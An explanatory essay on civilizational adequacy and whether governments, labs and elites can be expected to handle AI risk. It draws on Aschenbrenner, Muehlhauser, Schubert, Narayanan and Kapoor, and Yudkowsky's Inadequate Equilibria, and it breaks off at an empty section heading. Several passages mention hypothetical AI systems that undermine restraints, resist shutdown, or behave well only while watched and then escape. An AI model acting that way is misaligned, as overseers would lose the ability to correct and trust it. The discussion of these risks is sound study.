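# Civilizational adequacy and the expectation that competent people will handle AI risk

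## What does it mean to expect competent people to handle AI risk?

Civilizational adequacy is the degree to which a society's institutions, taken together, do what is needed to address a danger in time. The term is used in a debate about artificial intelligence (AI). Many people assume that if AI became dangerous, capable people in government, science and industry would notice and deal with it. Some writers on AI risk think this assumption is false, or at least untested. Much of their vocabulary comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. His book *Inadequate Equilibria* came out in November 2017. *MIRI's November 2017 Newsletter* (2017), reposted by the Future of Life Institute, announced it as a book on "civilizational dysfunction and outperformance". The term is now common in forum essays such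 as *Is There a Valley of Bad Civilizational Adequacy?*

To expect competent people to handle AI risk is to assume that if the danger were serious, somebody would be dealing with it. People who assume this rarely say so. Someone might read the statement, quoted in MIRI's *The Problem*, in which senior AI researchers place the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, feel briefly alarmed, and go back to work. This is a sensible way to live. Hardly anyone tests their own tap water or inspects the cable before getting into a lift, and hardly anyone is harmed as a result. The imagined group of sane, competent people already dealing with the danger is nicknamed "the adults in the room". In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, asked whether elites, the people who make the large decisions in government, business and science, could be expected to handle AI well.

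Leopold Aschenbrenner once believed that competent people would handle AI risk, and he has described losing that belief. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI much smarter than people. In a March 2023 blog post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, he recalled that the field had looked crowded from a distance. Everyone online seemed to be worrying about AI, there appeared to be plenty of money, and it was easy to assume that a lot of work was being done. Up close he found no "secret elite SEAL team" and far fewer researchers than he had supposed (about 300, on an estimate he thought generous), few of whom were working on what he considered the core of the problem.

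He returned to the point in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published online. In its last chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, he wrote that his scariest realization was that "there is no crack team coming to handle this". Children, he wrote, have an idealized view of the world in which heroic scientists, extremely able military men and calm leaders save the day when things get serious. Instead, he had found a handful of people behind the scenes trying desperately to keep things from falling apart, and perhaps a few hundred worldwide who understood what was coming. He admired them, but wrote that they were "just people".

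This is one insider's testimony, and some parts are stronger evidence than others. Aschenbrenner claimed to know, directly or through one acquaintance, everybody who could plausibly run a government project to build advanced AI. A secret team of any quality would probably have to recruit from that same small pool, so the fact that he hadn't met one is some evidence that none exists. His count of a few hundred people is weaker evidence, because it included only those who shared his forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, was strikingly plausible by 2027. It would leave out a civil servant preparing for a slower transition. A reply in Lawfare disputed the 2027 premise and pointed out that a delay of even a decade would change what governments ought to do. The reading group behind AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* revisited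 the essay in autumn 2025 and thought his trendline predictions were holding up. That supports his skill as a forecaster but doesn't show who else is working on the problem. He also has a financial stake in the forecast. Axios (2024) noted that he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, and Fortune (2025) later profiled him as a hedge fund manager benefiting from the AI boom. That gives him a reason to talk up the speed of AI progress, but no obvious reason to make up the claim that no competent team is handling the risk.

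Aschenbrenner did not become a pessimist when he lost this belief. In 2023 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within twenty years at about 5%, and expected society to respond forcefully once it recognized the danger, as America did to covid in the spring of 2020. The following year, in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that the US government would take charge of the technology by 2027 or 2028, but added that he was "not confident" it would be competent. He expected the authorities to act, but had doubts about when they would do so and how well.

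### Two kinds of adult

"Adults in the room" can mean the most capable officials, scientists and executives a society actually has, with their vanity and limited time. It can also mean idealised adults of a kind no society has ever had. Rose Hadshar (2025) deliberately used the phrase in the idealised sense in *What would adults in the room know about AI risk?*, which asks readers to imagine a world on the edge of an AI-powered future where everything is fine because sensible adults are steering. These are adults as children picture them, calm and indifferent to whether they get to be the hero. They are competent by an absolute standard, not just saner than the people around them, even on hard questions that nobody has faced before.

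Hadshar then listed what such people would know. They would have a grounded sense of how others will behave, such as whether the US government is likely to panic or whether China would follow through on a threat. They would have a principled view of which questions humanity can safely leave to AI systems and which it has to answer by human reasoning. They would keep track of which actions are hard to reverse, avoid most of them, and take the few necessary ones soberly. They would also know when to make a leap of faith, such as slowing down and trusting competitors to do the same. Hadshar deferred the question of what they would do, and idealised adults might not agree among themselves. One commenter on the essay held that the adult course is not to build a potential replacement for the human race until one is as sure as possible of doing it right, but conceded that the world had already gone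 past that point.

Aschenbrenner's crack team comes from the same childhood picture. His discovery that there is no such team is less startling than it sounds, since nobody has ever met the standard that picture sets. Competent people do exist in the everyday sense, because for any job some living person does it best. Neither observation settles whether the danger is under control, which depends on the danger itself.

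### What AI would demand

AI risk here means the chance that AI systems cause very great harm, including human extinction. Much of the worry is about superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, and about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

In a 2023 post, Aschenbrenner illustrates why alignment might get harder as AI systems improve. Developers at the time aligned their models largely by having people rate answers thumbs up or thumbs down and training the models toward the approved ones. Suppose a company asks a far more capable model for help running the business, and the model proposes a complicated series of actions and a large amount of computer code. If no human can follow the plan, raters cannot tell whether it breaks the law, so they cannot train the model to avoid illegal plans.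 The company could ask the model whether the plan is legal, but it would need some way of knowing that the model answers honestly. Aschenbrenner thought researchers had not solved this problem but could with enough effort.

A failure of alignment in a powerful enough system could lead to loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025), defines this as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use a stricter definition, on which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous year's edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on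 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses. The difference matters somewhat, because someone may still find a way to regain control even when no path is clear.

Control of an AI system would be hard to regain because people would also have lost the means of fixing the problem. When most technologies fail, people can still intervene. A regulator can withdraw a drug, and an airline can ground an aircraft. The *Singapore Consensus* considers the possibility that AI systems could actively undermine the measures meant to restrain them, and a system able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans would presumably try to prevent its own shutdown.

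People might also cede control passively. In AGI Friday's sketch, firms gradually give AI agents more autonomy to pursue goals such as profit, and more of the economy comes to run on them, while the systems' goals diverge subtly from what humans need. People can switch the systems off at first, but by the time they agree that the danger justifies doing so, they no longer can. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its scheme for responding to such incidents on the distinction between cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. According to the paper, the irreversible cases need not end in extinction, but the resulting state of affairs would last indefinitely.

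Bengio and colleagues call these scenarios hypothesised and find that expert opinion on their likelihood varies greatly. When their report appeared in February 2026, Computer Weekly summarised it as judging that AI systems could not yet bring about such a scenario, and that the evidence did not show when or how they might. The report also warns that, despite this uncertainty, managing the risk could take substantial advance preparation. An institution that waits for proof may therefore act too late, but most institutions need proof before anyone will fund preparation.

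### Adequate to what?

The people handling AI risk could be the most competent available and still lack the means to deal with it. Similarly, a village's volunteer fire brigade could be well drilled, quick to respond and the best within fifty miles, yet fail to save a burning chemical works because it has only one pump.

Institutions are adequate if they perform as well as the danger requires, and ranking them against one another doesn't show whether they do. Aschenbrenner made the same distinction about alignment research in 2023. The laboratories' best guess at a plan was to extend human supervision as far as possible, then use AI systems to help supervise more capable ones. He called this probably the closest thing to a plausible plan that anyone had, but he found it embarrassing that there was nothing better and asked for an effort that "matches the gravity of the challenge".

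It is harder to judge whether institutions are adequate when a danger is new, because what is required of them changes while they stay the same. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) begins with the Italian general Luigi Cadorna, who lost hundreds of thousands of men in futile frontal assaults on the Isonzo front in the First World War. Yudkowsky observed that people are slow to abandon obsolete methods and that AI is a very novel challenge. Historians can work out what response to a past disaster would have been enough, but nobody yet knows this for AI, and two well-informed people can disagree about whether the present response is adequate simply because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

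Civilizational adequacy also requires less than Hadshar's ideal. A society can be late, quarrelsome and wasteful and still do enough, if the danger leaves room for mistakes. People who stop expecting a crack team to handle the risk sometimes forget this and conclude that nobody will do anything. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* disputes this assumption, which is common in stories about the future of AI. It argues that substantial regulation is likely by default, and that the greater concern is whether the regulation will be any good.

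The words "taken together" matter because a competent system of institutions needs more than people who each do their own jobs well. A warning has to reach somebody with authority, that person needs a reason to act on it, and the separate actions have to add up to a solution. Airlines fly safely with pilots of ordinary talent because training, checklists and spare parts prevent or contain many failures. A system can also have flaws that would remain even if everyone in it were brilliant. For example, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by MIT researchers, collected the judgements of more than 270 experts, who saw a mismatch between the parties most vulnerable to AI risks and the parties most responsible for addressing them.

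*Against Aschenbrenner* makes a related point about states. It draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that the great powers of the twentieth century failed to eliminate threats to all of humanity because they treated those threats as matters of national security and answered them with military force and deterrence. On that account, every defence ministry could do its own job superbly and the threats would still remain. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner makes the dangerous world he describes more likely by casting superintelligence as a race that America must win.

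### Four tests

"Did they handle it?" is too blunt a question to put to a pandemic or a banking crisis, since the answer is nearly always "partly". Four narrower questions do better, and they apply in turn to each of the historical cases (pandemics, financial crises, nuclear weapons and nuclear power) and to the handling of AI so far:

1. Did institutions notice the danger?
2. Did they act before the harm?
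3. Did they act effectively?
4. Did they keep what they learned?

Someone with the power to act has to notice the risk. Aschenbrenner opened his last chapter with the physicist James Chadwick, who remembered realising in the spring of 1941 that a nuclear bomb was inevitable, and having nobody to talk to about it. The American and British governments had by then set up committees to study the question, which meets this requirement in a way that one physicist's private dread would not. The governments were still some way from acting, and Aschenbrenner credits Chadwick's 1941 report for the British government with finally spurring the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, into action.

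Whether a society acted before the harm should be judged by what people could have known at the time, and even an excellent effort fails this test if it starts afterwards. A response is effective if it reduces the harm by as much as the danger required. A new committee or a summit declaration shows only activity. Keeping what they learned means that the staff, stockpiles, rules and budgets are still there years later, when the subject has left the news. A society can do well on one test and badly on another. Aschenbrenner, for example, forecast that the US government would notice the danger, quite possibly late, but had grave doubts about how effective its response would be.

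How much each test matters depends on the danger. A society that failed to prepare for a flood can rebuild and raise its dykes before the next one, which partly makes up for the failure. If humans permanently lost control of AI, they would have no later chance to apply the lesson, so nearly everything would depend on acting before the harm. Learning would matter only before that point, because institutions must remember a warning shot (a harmful event short of catastrophe that reveals a larger danger) to benefit from it.

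## What is the best case for expecting a competent response?

Institutions can act before the harm only if they see it coming, and the best-known argument for optimism about AI starts there. When Muehlhauser asked in 2013 whether elites would handle human-level AI well, he also sketched how somebody might argue that they would. He took the structure from Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies AI and catastrophic risks, but warned that Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details. Muehlhauser did not endorse it himself. He offered it as a rough argument for hope, in three steps:

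1. Visible signals will precede advanced AI.
2. Elites who see the signals will take safety measures.
3. Those measures will be enough.

For the first step, Muehlhauser pointed to how AI research usually progresses. New ideas often need years of tweaking, and performance in fields such as vision, speech and games had mostly improved smoothly. More people would take notice each time a machine matched humans at a task, and this would happen more often as the technology matured. Researchers could also track how good AI systems were becoming at improving AI. Many people fear that ability most because it could make progress very fast, but a system would probably need something close to general intelligence to have it.

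Muehlhauser, however, put the chance of no visible signals above 10%. Events since then have favored the optimists on this step. By 2023 the public was using capable chatbots and senior researchers were warning of extinction. But people can see a signal without agreeing that it is time to act on it. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that AGI would have no "fire alarm", meaning an event after which everyone knows it is time to act and nobody fears looking foolish for acting. He thought researchers would keep finding their own work difficult until very late, and would take the difficulty as a sign that AGI was far off. This could happen even if there were many visible signals.

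Elites have some record of acting on warning signs. Muehlhauser cited effective measures against asteroids and the large sums going into climate change. Self-interest might also motivate elites more on AI than it has on the climate. A minister who neglects emissions can expect much of the damage to fall on other countries and later generations, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill the minister. Muehlhauser replied that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning. He cited climate change on both sides, as a problem that attracts large resources and, along with the Iraq War and the 2008 financial crisis, as one that elites have handled unwisely. Both descriptions are fair, but it is much easier to show that elites do something about a visible danger than that they do enough.

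The third step had the weakest support. Leaders could find the best experts with crude rules, such as looking for Nobel prizes. The easiest AI designs to build might also make it easy to adjust how much a system acts on its own. Early AI systems might help solve the safety problems of later ones, and arms races might be possible to overcome. Muehlhauser thought the measures would probably fall short. The Nobel rule helps little when eminent experts disagree, as they do about AI. Using early systems to make later ones safe was still a plan when Aschenbrenner looked at it ten years later.

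### Self-interest, information and profit

Muehlhauser followed this with *Elites and AI* (2013), a collection of opinions that he and two interns happened to find. He warned that it represented no particular group, so it can't be used as a poll, though the reasons people gave are still useful.

Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, was optimistic. He pointed out that a catastrophe from AI would harm people alive at the time, so even someone indifferent to the far future has a motive to prevent it. He thought information about the danger was far easier to find than in the 1950s and would become easier still. He also expected people to check risks more as societies acquired more skilled labour. More doubtfully, he held that the most powerful people tend to be the most rational, and that this tendency would strengthen. Anna Salamon, then at MIRI, argued that somebody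 would have profited if Germany had won the race for the atomic bomb, but nobody profits from an AI that kills everyone.

The economist James Miller answered that with an analogy. If the world will end unless a racehorse with poor odds wins, a gambler should bet everything on her, because he will either win or lose money that no longer matters. An investor in dangerous AI is in the same position, since a catastrophe that ruined the company would also ruin everyone else. Nobody wants the catastrophe, but each competitor may still gain by accepting a little more risk than the others. Robin Hanson, another economist, called Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely but did not explain why.

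Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the most careful of the hopeful accounts. He expected it to become fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that broadly human-level AI was coming, and expected researchers and governments to shift their attention accordingly. He expected much of the remaining effort to come from commercial incentives. A company selling an AI bookkeeper that invents invoices will lose its customers, so as long as control of AI systems is visibly unsatisfactory, firms have about as much reason to improve it as to make the systems more capable. He also expected each new control problem to follow a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes, which would give engineers practice.

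However, customers pay for the control they can see, and a system that behaves well whenever anyone is checking is a good product until it stops behaving well. Wei Dai, a cryptographer in the same collection, described a scenario in which AI improves steadily and control seems to improve with it, until some system crosses a threshold and escapes. Elites might try to slow AI development at the last minute, but probably too late. Christiano's ladder of slightly harder problems works only if people can notice and survive failures on the lower rungs, and he himself wrote at some length about what could go wrong.

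### Warnings and predictions

Stefan Schubert gives a different reason to doubt pessimistic forecasts. He thinks people who forecast disasters tend to underestimate how much others will do to avoid them, a tendency he named sleepwalk bias. Marx, for example, predicted that the ruling classes would fail to prevent revolution. Schubert suggests the bias arises because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and because people confuse warnings with predictions.

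A warning describes what will happen unless somebody acts, while a prediction also accounts for what people will probably do. Suppose an engineer thinks that a dam has a 60% chance of bursting if nobody repairs it, and a 90% chance of getting a repair that makes it safe. The engineer would be right to warn that the dam will probably burst unless it is repaired, but badly wrong to predict that it will probably burst, because the overall chance is 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%. The engineer may make the prediction anyway, because listeners who hear only a warning can assume that someone will take care of the problem. A flat prediction of disaster is better at getting them to act, and if they prevent the disaster, the prediction turns out to be false.

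On this view, people who forecast an AI catastrophe may be too gloomy. Schubert offered sleepwalk bias as one consideration that others might outweigh. People who study such risks for a living may already have corrected for it, or overcorrected. He also thought that people are more likely to sleepwalk into disaster when they cannot see the danger in time or cannot do much about it once they have, and that forecasters give too little weight to this difference. Optimism can also defeat itself. If the engineer announces that the dam is 94% safe because somebody always repairs dams, people become less likely to repair it.

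Scott Adams, the cartoonist who drew *Dilbert*, made a much bolder claim in his law of slow-moving disasters, which says that whenever humanity can see a disaster coming, "we find a way to avoid it". His examples were famine, nuclear war, the exhaustion of oil and the American national debt. They vary in how well they support the law. Malthus expected famine only if population grew without limit, which makes his forecast a warning in Schubert's sense. The Cold War ended because the Soviet Union fell apart, to nearly everyone's surprise, which is not the same as people finding a way to avoid nuclear war. Adams's evidence about the debt was a shrinking deficit, but a government with a shrinking deficit is still adding to its debt.

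One counterexample is enough to refute a "whenever" claim, and there are several. Canada closed the cod fishery off Newfoundland in 1992, after inshore fishermen had warned for years that the fish were disappearing. Such cases don't count against Schubert, who never denied that people sometimes fail to avoid disasters they see coming.

### Ozone, asteroids and the year 2000

People often cite three cases as proof that societies can deal with a danger they have foreseen. The most impressive is the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses continued. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and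 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987. At first the treaty required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. Later amendments required a full phase-out, and countries have now eliminated roughly 99% of the substances the treaty controls. Scientists expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

Anyone who extended the trend in CFC use in 1974 would have forecast something much worse than what happened, so the case supports Schubert. It supports Adams less well, because thirteen years passed between the warning and the treaty, and the ozone hole opened in the meantime. Governments could act late and still solve the problem because CFCs break down over decades and the ozone then recovers.

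Institutions acted on the threat from asteroids before it had caused any harm. In 1998 Congress gave NASA ten years to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, the size that could cause a global catastrophe. NASA met that target around 2011, a few years late. Congress also asked for 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020, but astronomers had found fewer than half by then. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour, which suggests that deflection could work. The overall record is good on the worst danger but mediocre on the next worst. It must have helped that no industry profits from leaving asteroids undiscovered.

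The year-2000 bug is harder to interpret. Many older programs stored the year as two digits and would have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Estimates of the worldwide cost of repairs ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion, of which the United States spent perhaps $100 billion. Only minor failures followed, and Schubert includes the bug among the disasters that people may have averted by determined effort. But Italy, Russia and South Korea had prepared much less and had almost as few problems. They may have depended less on vulnerable computers, or benefited from repairs that software companies made for all their customers. The danger may also have been exaggerated. If so, forecasters were too gloomy, but not for the reason Schubert gives.

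All three stories ended well, which is a large part of why people tell them. A fair test would list warnings as people made them at the time, including those about cod and climate change, and record how each turned out. Neither Schubert nor Adams did this. Picking examples from memory leaves out dangers that people foresaw and failed to prevent, and it credits societies with averting some disasters that were never going to happen. The three stories still support the conclusion that forecasters who leave out the response will tend to be too pessimistic, but they cannot show by how much, or how often the response is good enough.

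### Did society start paying attention?

Matthew Barnett applied similar reasoning to AI in his 2023 essay on the social response to AI risk, in which he disputed the assumption of what he called an "inattentive humanity". The researcher Marius Hobbhahn, for example, wrote a story in which somebody uses AI to create a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert had already objected that this was implausible, because people understand oil spills and would be much more frightened of harm from a poorly understood technology that was growing more powerful every year.

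Barnett thought events had strengthened the point. Within a year there had been a US executive order on AI safety, a British summit, a congressional hearing, the statement on extinction risk, and an open letter calling for a pause in training larger models. All this had happened while AI was still relatively harmless and had barely affected the economy. Judging by the timing, he thought impressive language models had prompted it more than any campaign by people already worried about AI. He concluded that society would give the problem nearly the attention and diligence it deserves.

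He also made a checkable forecast, putting the probability at between 60% and 90% that the United States would adopt, before 2035, safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. For instance, developers might have to test a model inside a simulation or have a second model judge whether its answers were honest. His reasons were that people think ahead and often listen to experts, that capabilities would grow noticeably over years, and that people naturally care about not being killed. If deception proved very hard to detect, he expected evidence of this to build up and regulators to adjust.

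Most of what Barnett listed in 2023 was talk, which governments can easily supply. The executive order was more substantial, but a new president revoked it in January 2025. A burst of concern that follows a startling product may fade as the product becomes familiar, so one remarkable year is weak evidence about whether institutions will keep what they learned. Barnett himself raised another objection, that legislators can pay close attention to a technology and still write bad rules for it. In 1998, for example, Congress passed a copyright law that made it a crime to get round digital locks even without copyright infringement, and critics blame it for discouraging research on cryptography. He also accepted that alignment might be so difficult that no normal amount of regulation would be enough, although he saw no strong evidence for this.

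### Time to adapt

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions will have time to make mistakes and correct them. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects, but over decades. New AI methods can appear quickly, but companies then have to turn them into products, organisations have to adopt those products, and people have to rearrange their work around them. American factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned whole buildings around it, nearly forty years after the first central power station opened.

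Where mistakes are dangerous, they expect caution to slow adoption further. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make hospitals careful. Even casual use can be lighter than adoption figures suggest. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. A system would have to prove reliable in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with major ones, and a robot that ran red lights to fetch paperclips would quickly be taken out of service and fixed.

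Slow adoption gives regulators time to make AI companies bear the cost of cutting corners on safety, as regulation eventually did when steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies competed that way. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has outlasted the more aggressive Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media went worse because it was hard to prove which harms came from the companies' algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some uses of AI will resemble social media, and that very rapid adoption could leave regulators too late to intervene. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission for anyone worried about an arms race.

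*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) counters that the boldest adopters set the pace, however long the careful ones wait. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. While hospitals deliberated over sepsis tools, doctors simply started using ChatGPT, and one survey found that 76% of them used it for clinical decisions. That figure counts anyone who uses it at all, so it does not answer the point about working hours. The paper's argument about AI laboratories is more serious. Laboratories face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone, and already use their newest models to build the next ones. If the danger comes from AI that rapidly improves AI, it could arise in a few laboratories while the rest of the economy was still running pilot schemes.

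Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that better technical design cannot remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. As evidence that AI self-improvement is still some way off, their *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay based on two case studies, which found that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are a small sample, and the finding may not hold for long in a field that moves this fast. Their argument about safety also depends less on slow diffusion than many readers suppose. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that it rests mainly on a separate claim, that people can keep AI systems under control without solving alignment and that doing so does not look especially hard. Someone could accept everything they say about slow diffusion in factories and hospitals and still reject that claim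 about control.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out what the two camps agree on. It defines strong AGI as systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that if developers built and deployed it within a decade, things would not be normal at all. They disagree about whether that will happen. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon. How long institutions have to adapt therefore depends on when strong AGI arrives, and slow adoption in the past cannot settle that. Both sides also agree that alignment is unsolved, that AI systems will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss, and that governments need more technical expertise to follow what the industry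 is doing. The point about tests matters for Christiano's hope, because a firm has little commercial reason to fix a fault that nobody has found.

Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded more on misuse. In May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they acknowledged that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. Their remedy is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. This would include helping hospitals and power grids find their own security flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they admit that the US federal government is not known for doing this well. Even transparency and auditing rules, which both camps support, had produced no concrete federal action.

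## How can capable people together leave an obvious problem unsolved?

A problem can persist for years even when everybody would like it solved and nobody is especially stupid or wicked. For example, a government may fail to adopt rules that both camps support. Yudkowsky tried to explain such failures in *Inadequate Equilibria*, mostly with ideas from ordinary economics, and he claimed to have added little except some names.

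### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

In the book's opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), Yudkowsky retells an old joke about an economist who won't pick up a $20 bill because, if it were real, somebody would already have taken it. The economist is being silly if the bill is on a quiet street, but he is probably right if it has supposedly lain on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours. People who expect others to handle AI risk reason the same way, and Yudkowsky wanted to know where this reasoning works.

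The expectation that capable people will have fixed an obvious problem works best in an efficient market, where you can't predict the average change in price. Shares in a large company may jump or crash tomorrow, but if public evidence showed that they were 5% too cheap, traders would buy them until they no longer were. Thousands of well-paid people look for such errors, and whoever finds one profits by correcting it.

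Yudkowsky calls a market inexploitable when its prices are predictably wrong but nobody can make money from the error. He imagines a boom town where 20,000 naive buyers compete for 10,000 houses while 10,000 fund managers foresee a crash. If the managers expected shares to crash, they could borrow some, sell them and buy them back after the fall, and their selling would push the price down immediately. They can't do this with houses, so they can only stay away while the naive buyers bid prices up. But someone would quickly buy any underpriced house, so the town should have plenty of overpriced houses and hardly any bargains.

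Adequacy extends the idea beyond money. Yudkowsky calls part of society adequate at, say, saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people have already taken every obvious opportunity that good. He uses a simple model of academic research to show how it could fall short. Researchers take any project that yields at least two citations per day of work, and grantmakers fund whatever brings them enough prestige. Nobody does a cheap project that would save many lives but bring few citations and little prestige. When two parts of a system are broken, fixing one may achieve nothing, since a lone altruistic researcher can't get funding and a lone altruistic grantmaker can't find anyone qualified to do the work. Everyone is already competing hard for citations and prestige, which leaves no spare capacity for such projects.

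### Three causes of failure

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups, though he admits to forcing some cases to fit. One is that the people who make a decision may not benefit from making it well. Another is asymmetric information, where somebody knows what should happen but can't convince the person who decides. Economists usually explain this with used cars. A seller may know that her $10,000 car is sound, but a buyer who can't tell will offer only $8,000 in case it isn't. Owners of good cars then stop selling, so the average car on the market gets worse and buyers offer even less. Warnings have the same problem. An official who hears five hundred people insist that their cause is urgent can't easily tell which of them is right, and that person can't prove it by insisting harder.

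Yudkowsky gives most weight to bad Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. For example, buyers and sellers use the classified advertising site Craigslist because they can find each other there. Everyone might be happier on a better site, but whoever moved first would find it empty. Beliefs can also lock people in. If early investors think that later investors will back only red-haired founders, they will turn down a promising blonde founder, because her company would run out of money at the next funding round. This can continue even if no investor thinks hair colour matters, so long as each expects the others to care.

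### A game between two companies

A game with made-up numbers shows how this might work in AI. Two companies are developing the same technology, and each can be careful or fast. The table gives one company's payoffs, and its rival faces the same choices and payoffs.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 4 | 0 |
| **Fast** | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Suppose a company that is fast against a careful rival gets 3. A company that switches alone then drops from 4 to 3 if both were careful, and from 2 to 0 if both were fast. Neither company wants to switch in either case, so both outcomes are Nash equilibria, although both companies prefer the careful one. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game.

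Whether a company should be careful depends on how much it trusts its rival. If it thinks the rival will be careful with probability p, being careful yields 4p on average, and being fast yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Being careful is better only if p is above two thirds. Two companies that each put the chance at 60% will both be fast, and both will end up worse off than if both had been careful. To fix this, they need assurance, such as an inspection or a public commitment that a company would lose a lot by breaking, but nobody has to punish them.

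If being fast against a careful rival instead pays 5, each company does better by being fast whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to be fast. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Assurance no longer helps, because a company that is certain its rival will be careful still gains by being fast. The companies need enforcement. A fine of more than 1 for being fast would make mutual care an equilibrium, and a fine of more than 2 would make it the only one. If inspectors catch only half of the offenders, the fines have to be twice as large.

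Yudkowsky finds it unsurprising that people struggle with the prisoner's dilemma when nobody can enforce an agreement. He is more frustrated by cases like the stag hunt, where a better outcome would sustain itself once people reached it. It matters which game AI companies are playing, and they may disagree about it. A company that thinks a catastrophe would ruin everyone may see a stag hunt, while one that expects the winner to take the whole market sees a prisoner's dilemma.

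### Soybean oil

Yudkowsky's longest example concerns babies who can't digest food, whom hospitals feed through a vein. From 1961 the fat in this feed came from soybean oil. Its designers had matched the amount of fat in breast milk, but they treated fat as a single substance. Soybean oil is rich in omega-6 fat, and the body converts its kind of omega-3 poorly into the form it needs. Many of the babies developed liver disease. In a trial that Yudkowsky took from a popular health book, 12 of 49 infants on soybean oil died and 6 needed a liver transplant. Of 42 infants who received fish oil instead, 3 died and 1 needed a transplant.

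Yet in 2012, by his account, only one American hospital could provide the fish-oil version, and selling it across state lines was illegal. Then the only manufacturer approved to add soybean oil left the US market. For a year or two some patients received no fat at all, until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed hospitals to import feed from Europe. By 2016 a doctor could apply for an emergency permit to use Omegaven, a fish-oil product, on a baby whose liver was already damaged.

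He tells much of this as a conversation in which a visitor from a better-run planet keeps asking why nobody fixes the problem. The answer is that everyone involved is responding sensibly to everyone else. A large trial might settle the matter, but journals prefer discoveries to confirmations, so a scientist would gain little by running one. Doctors might not hear of the result. Most hospitals don't publish how their patients fare, so one that switched to fish oil would not attract more patients. Approval is expensive for manufacturers. Politicians could change the rules, but few voters would understand the complaint, and American elections discourage people from voting for an outsider who took it up.

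The medical evidence is less clear than this suggests. *Lipid emulsions in the treatment and prevention of parenteral nutrition–associated liver disease* (Nandivada, Fell and colleagues, 2016) also implicates components of soybean oil, but describes the disease as having several causes. The trial did not assign infants to the two oils at random. Doctors also give Omegaven in limited doses, so some of the improvement may have come from giving less fat. According to MDedge, observational data suggest that low doses of soybean oil reduce the disease too, but randomised trials have found no change in cholestasis, in which bile stops flowing properly. Too little fat can also stunt a newborn's growth and brain development. Regulators therefore had better reasons to hesitate than the visitor hears about, though these reasons don't explain why they allowed imports only after a shortage of one or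 two years.

The system was also less stuck than Yudkowsky implied. Encyclopedia.pub dates the first study of fish oil as a treatment for the disease, in two infants, to 2006. According to Harvard Medical School's *Intravenous Lipid Emulsions*, the FDA approved Omegaven for children with the disease on June 27, 2018, which was seven months after the book came out. Twelve years is a terrible delay for a family with a sick child, but the approval came without anyone first reforming the journals, the hospitals or the voting system. Yudkowsky's previous example had also improved. Hospitals could have prevented many bloodstream infections with a five-item checklist that included washing hands, but for years they mostly didn't. By 2015 enough of them had adopted such precautions for infections to fall by 43% nationwide, so he looked for another example.

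### The Bank of Japan

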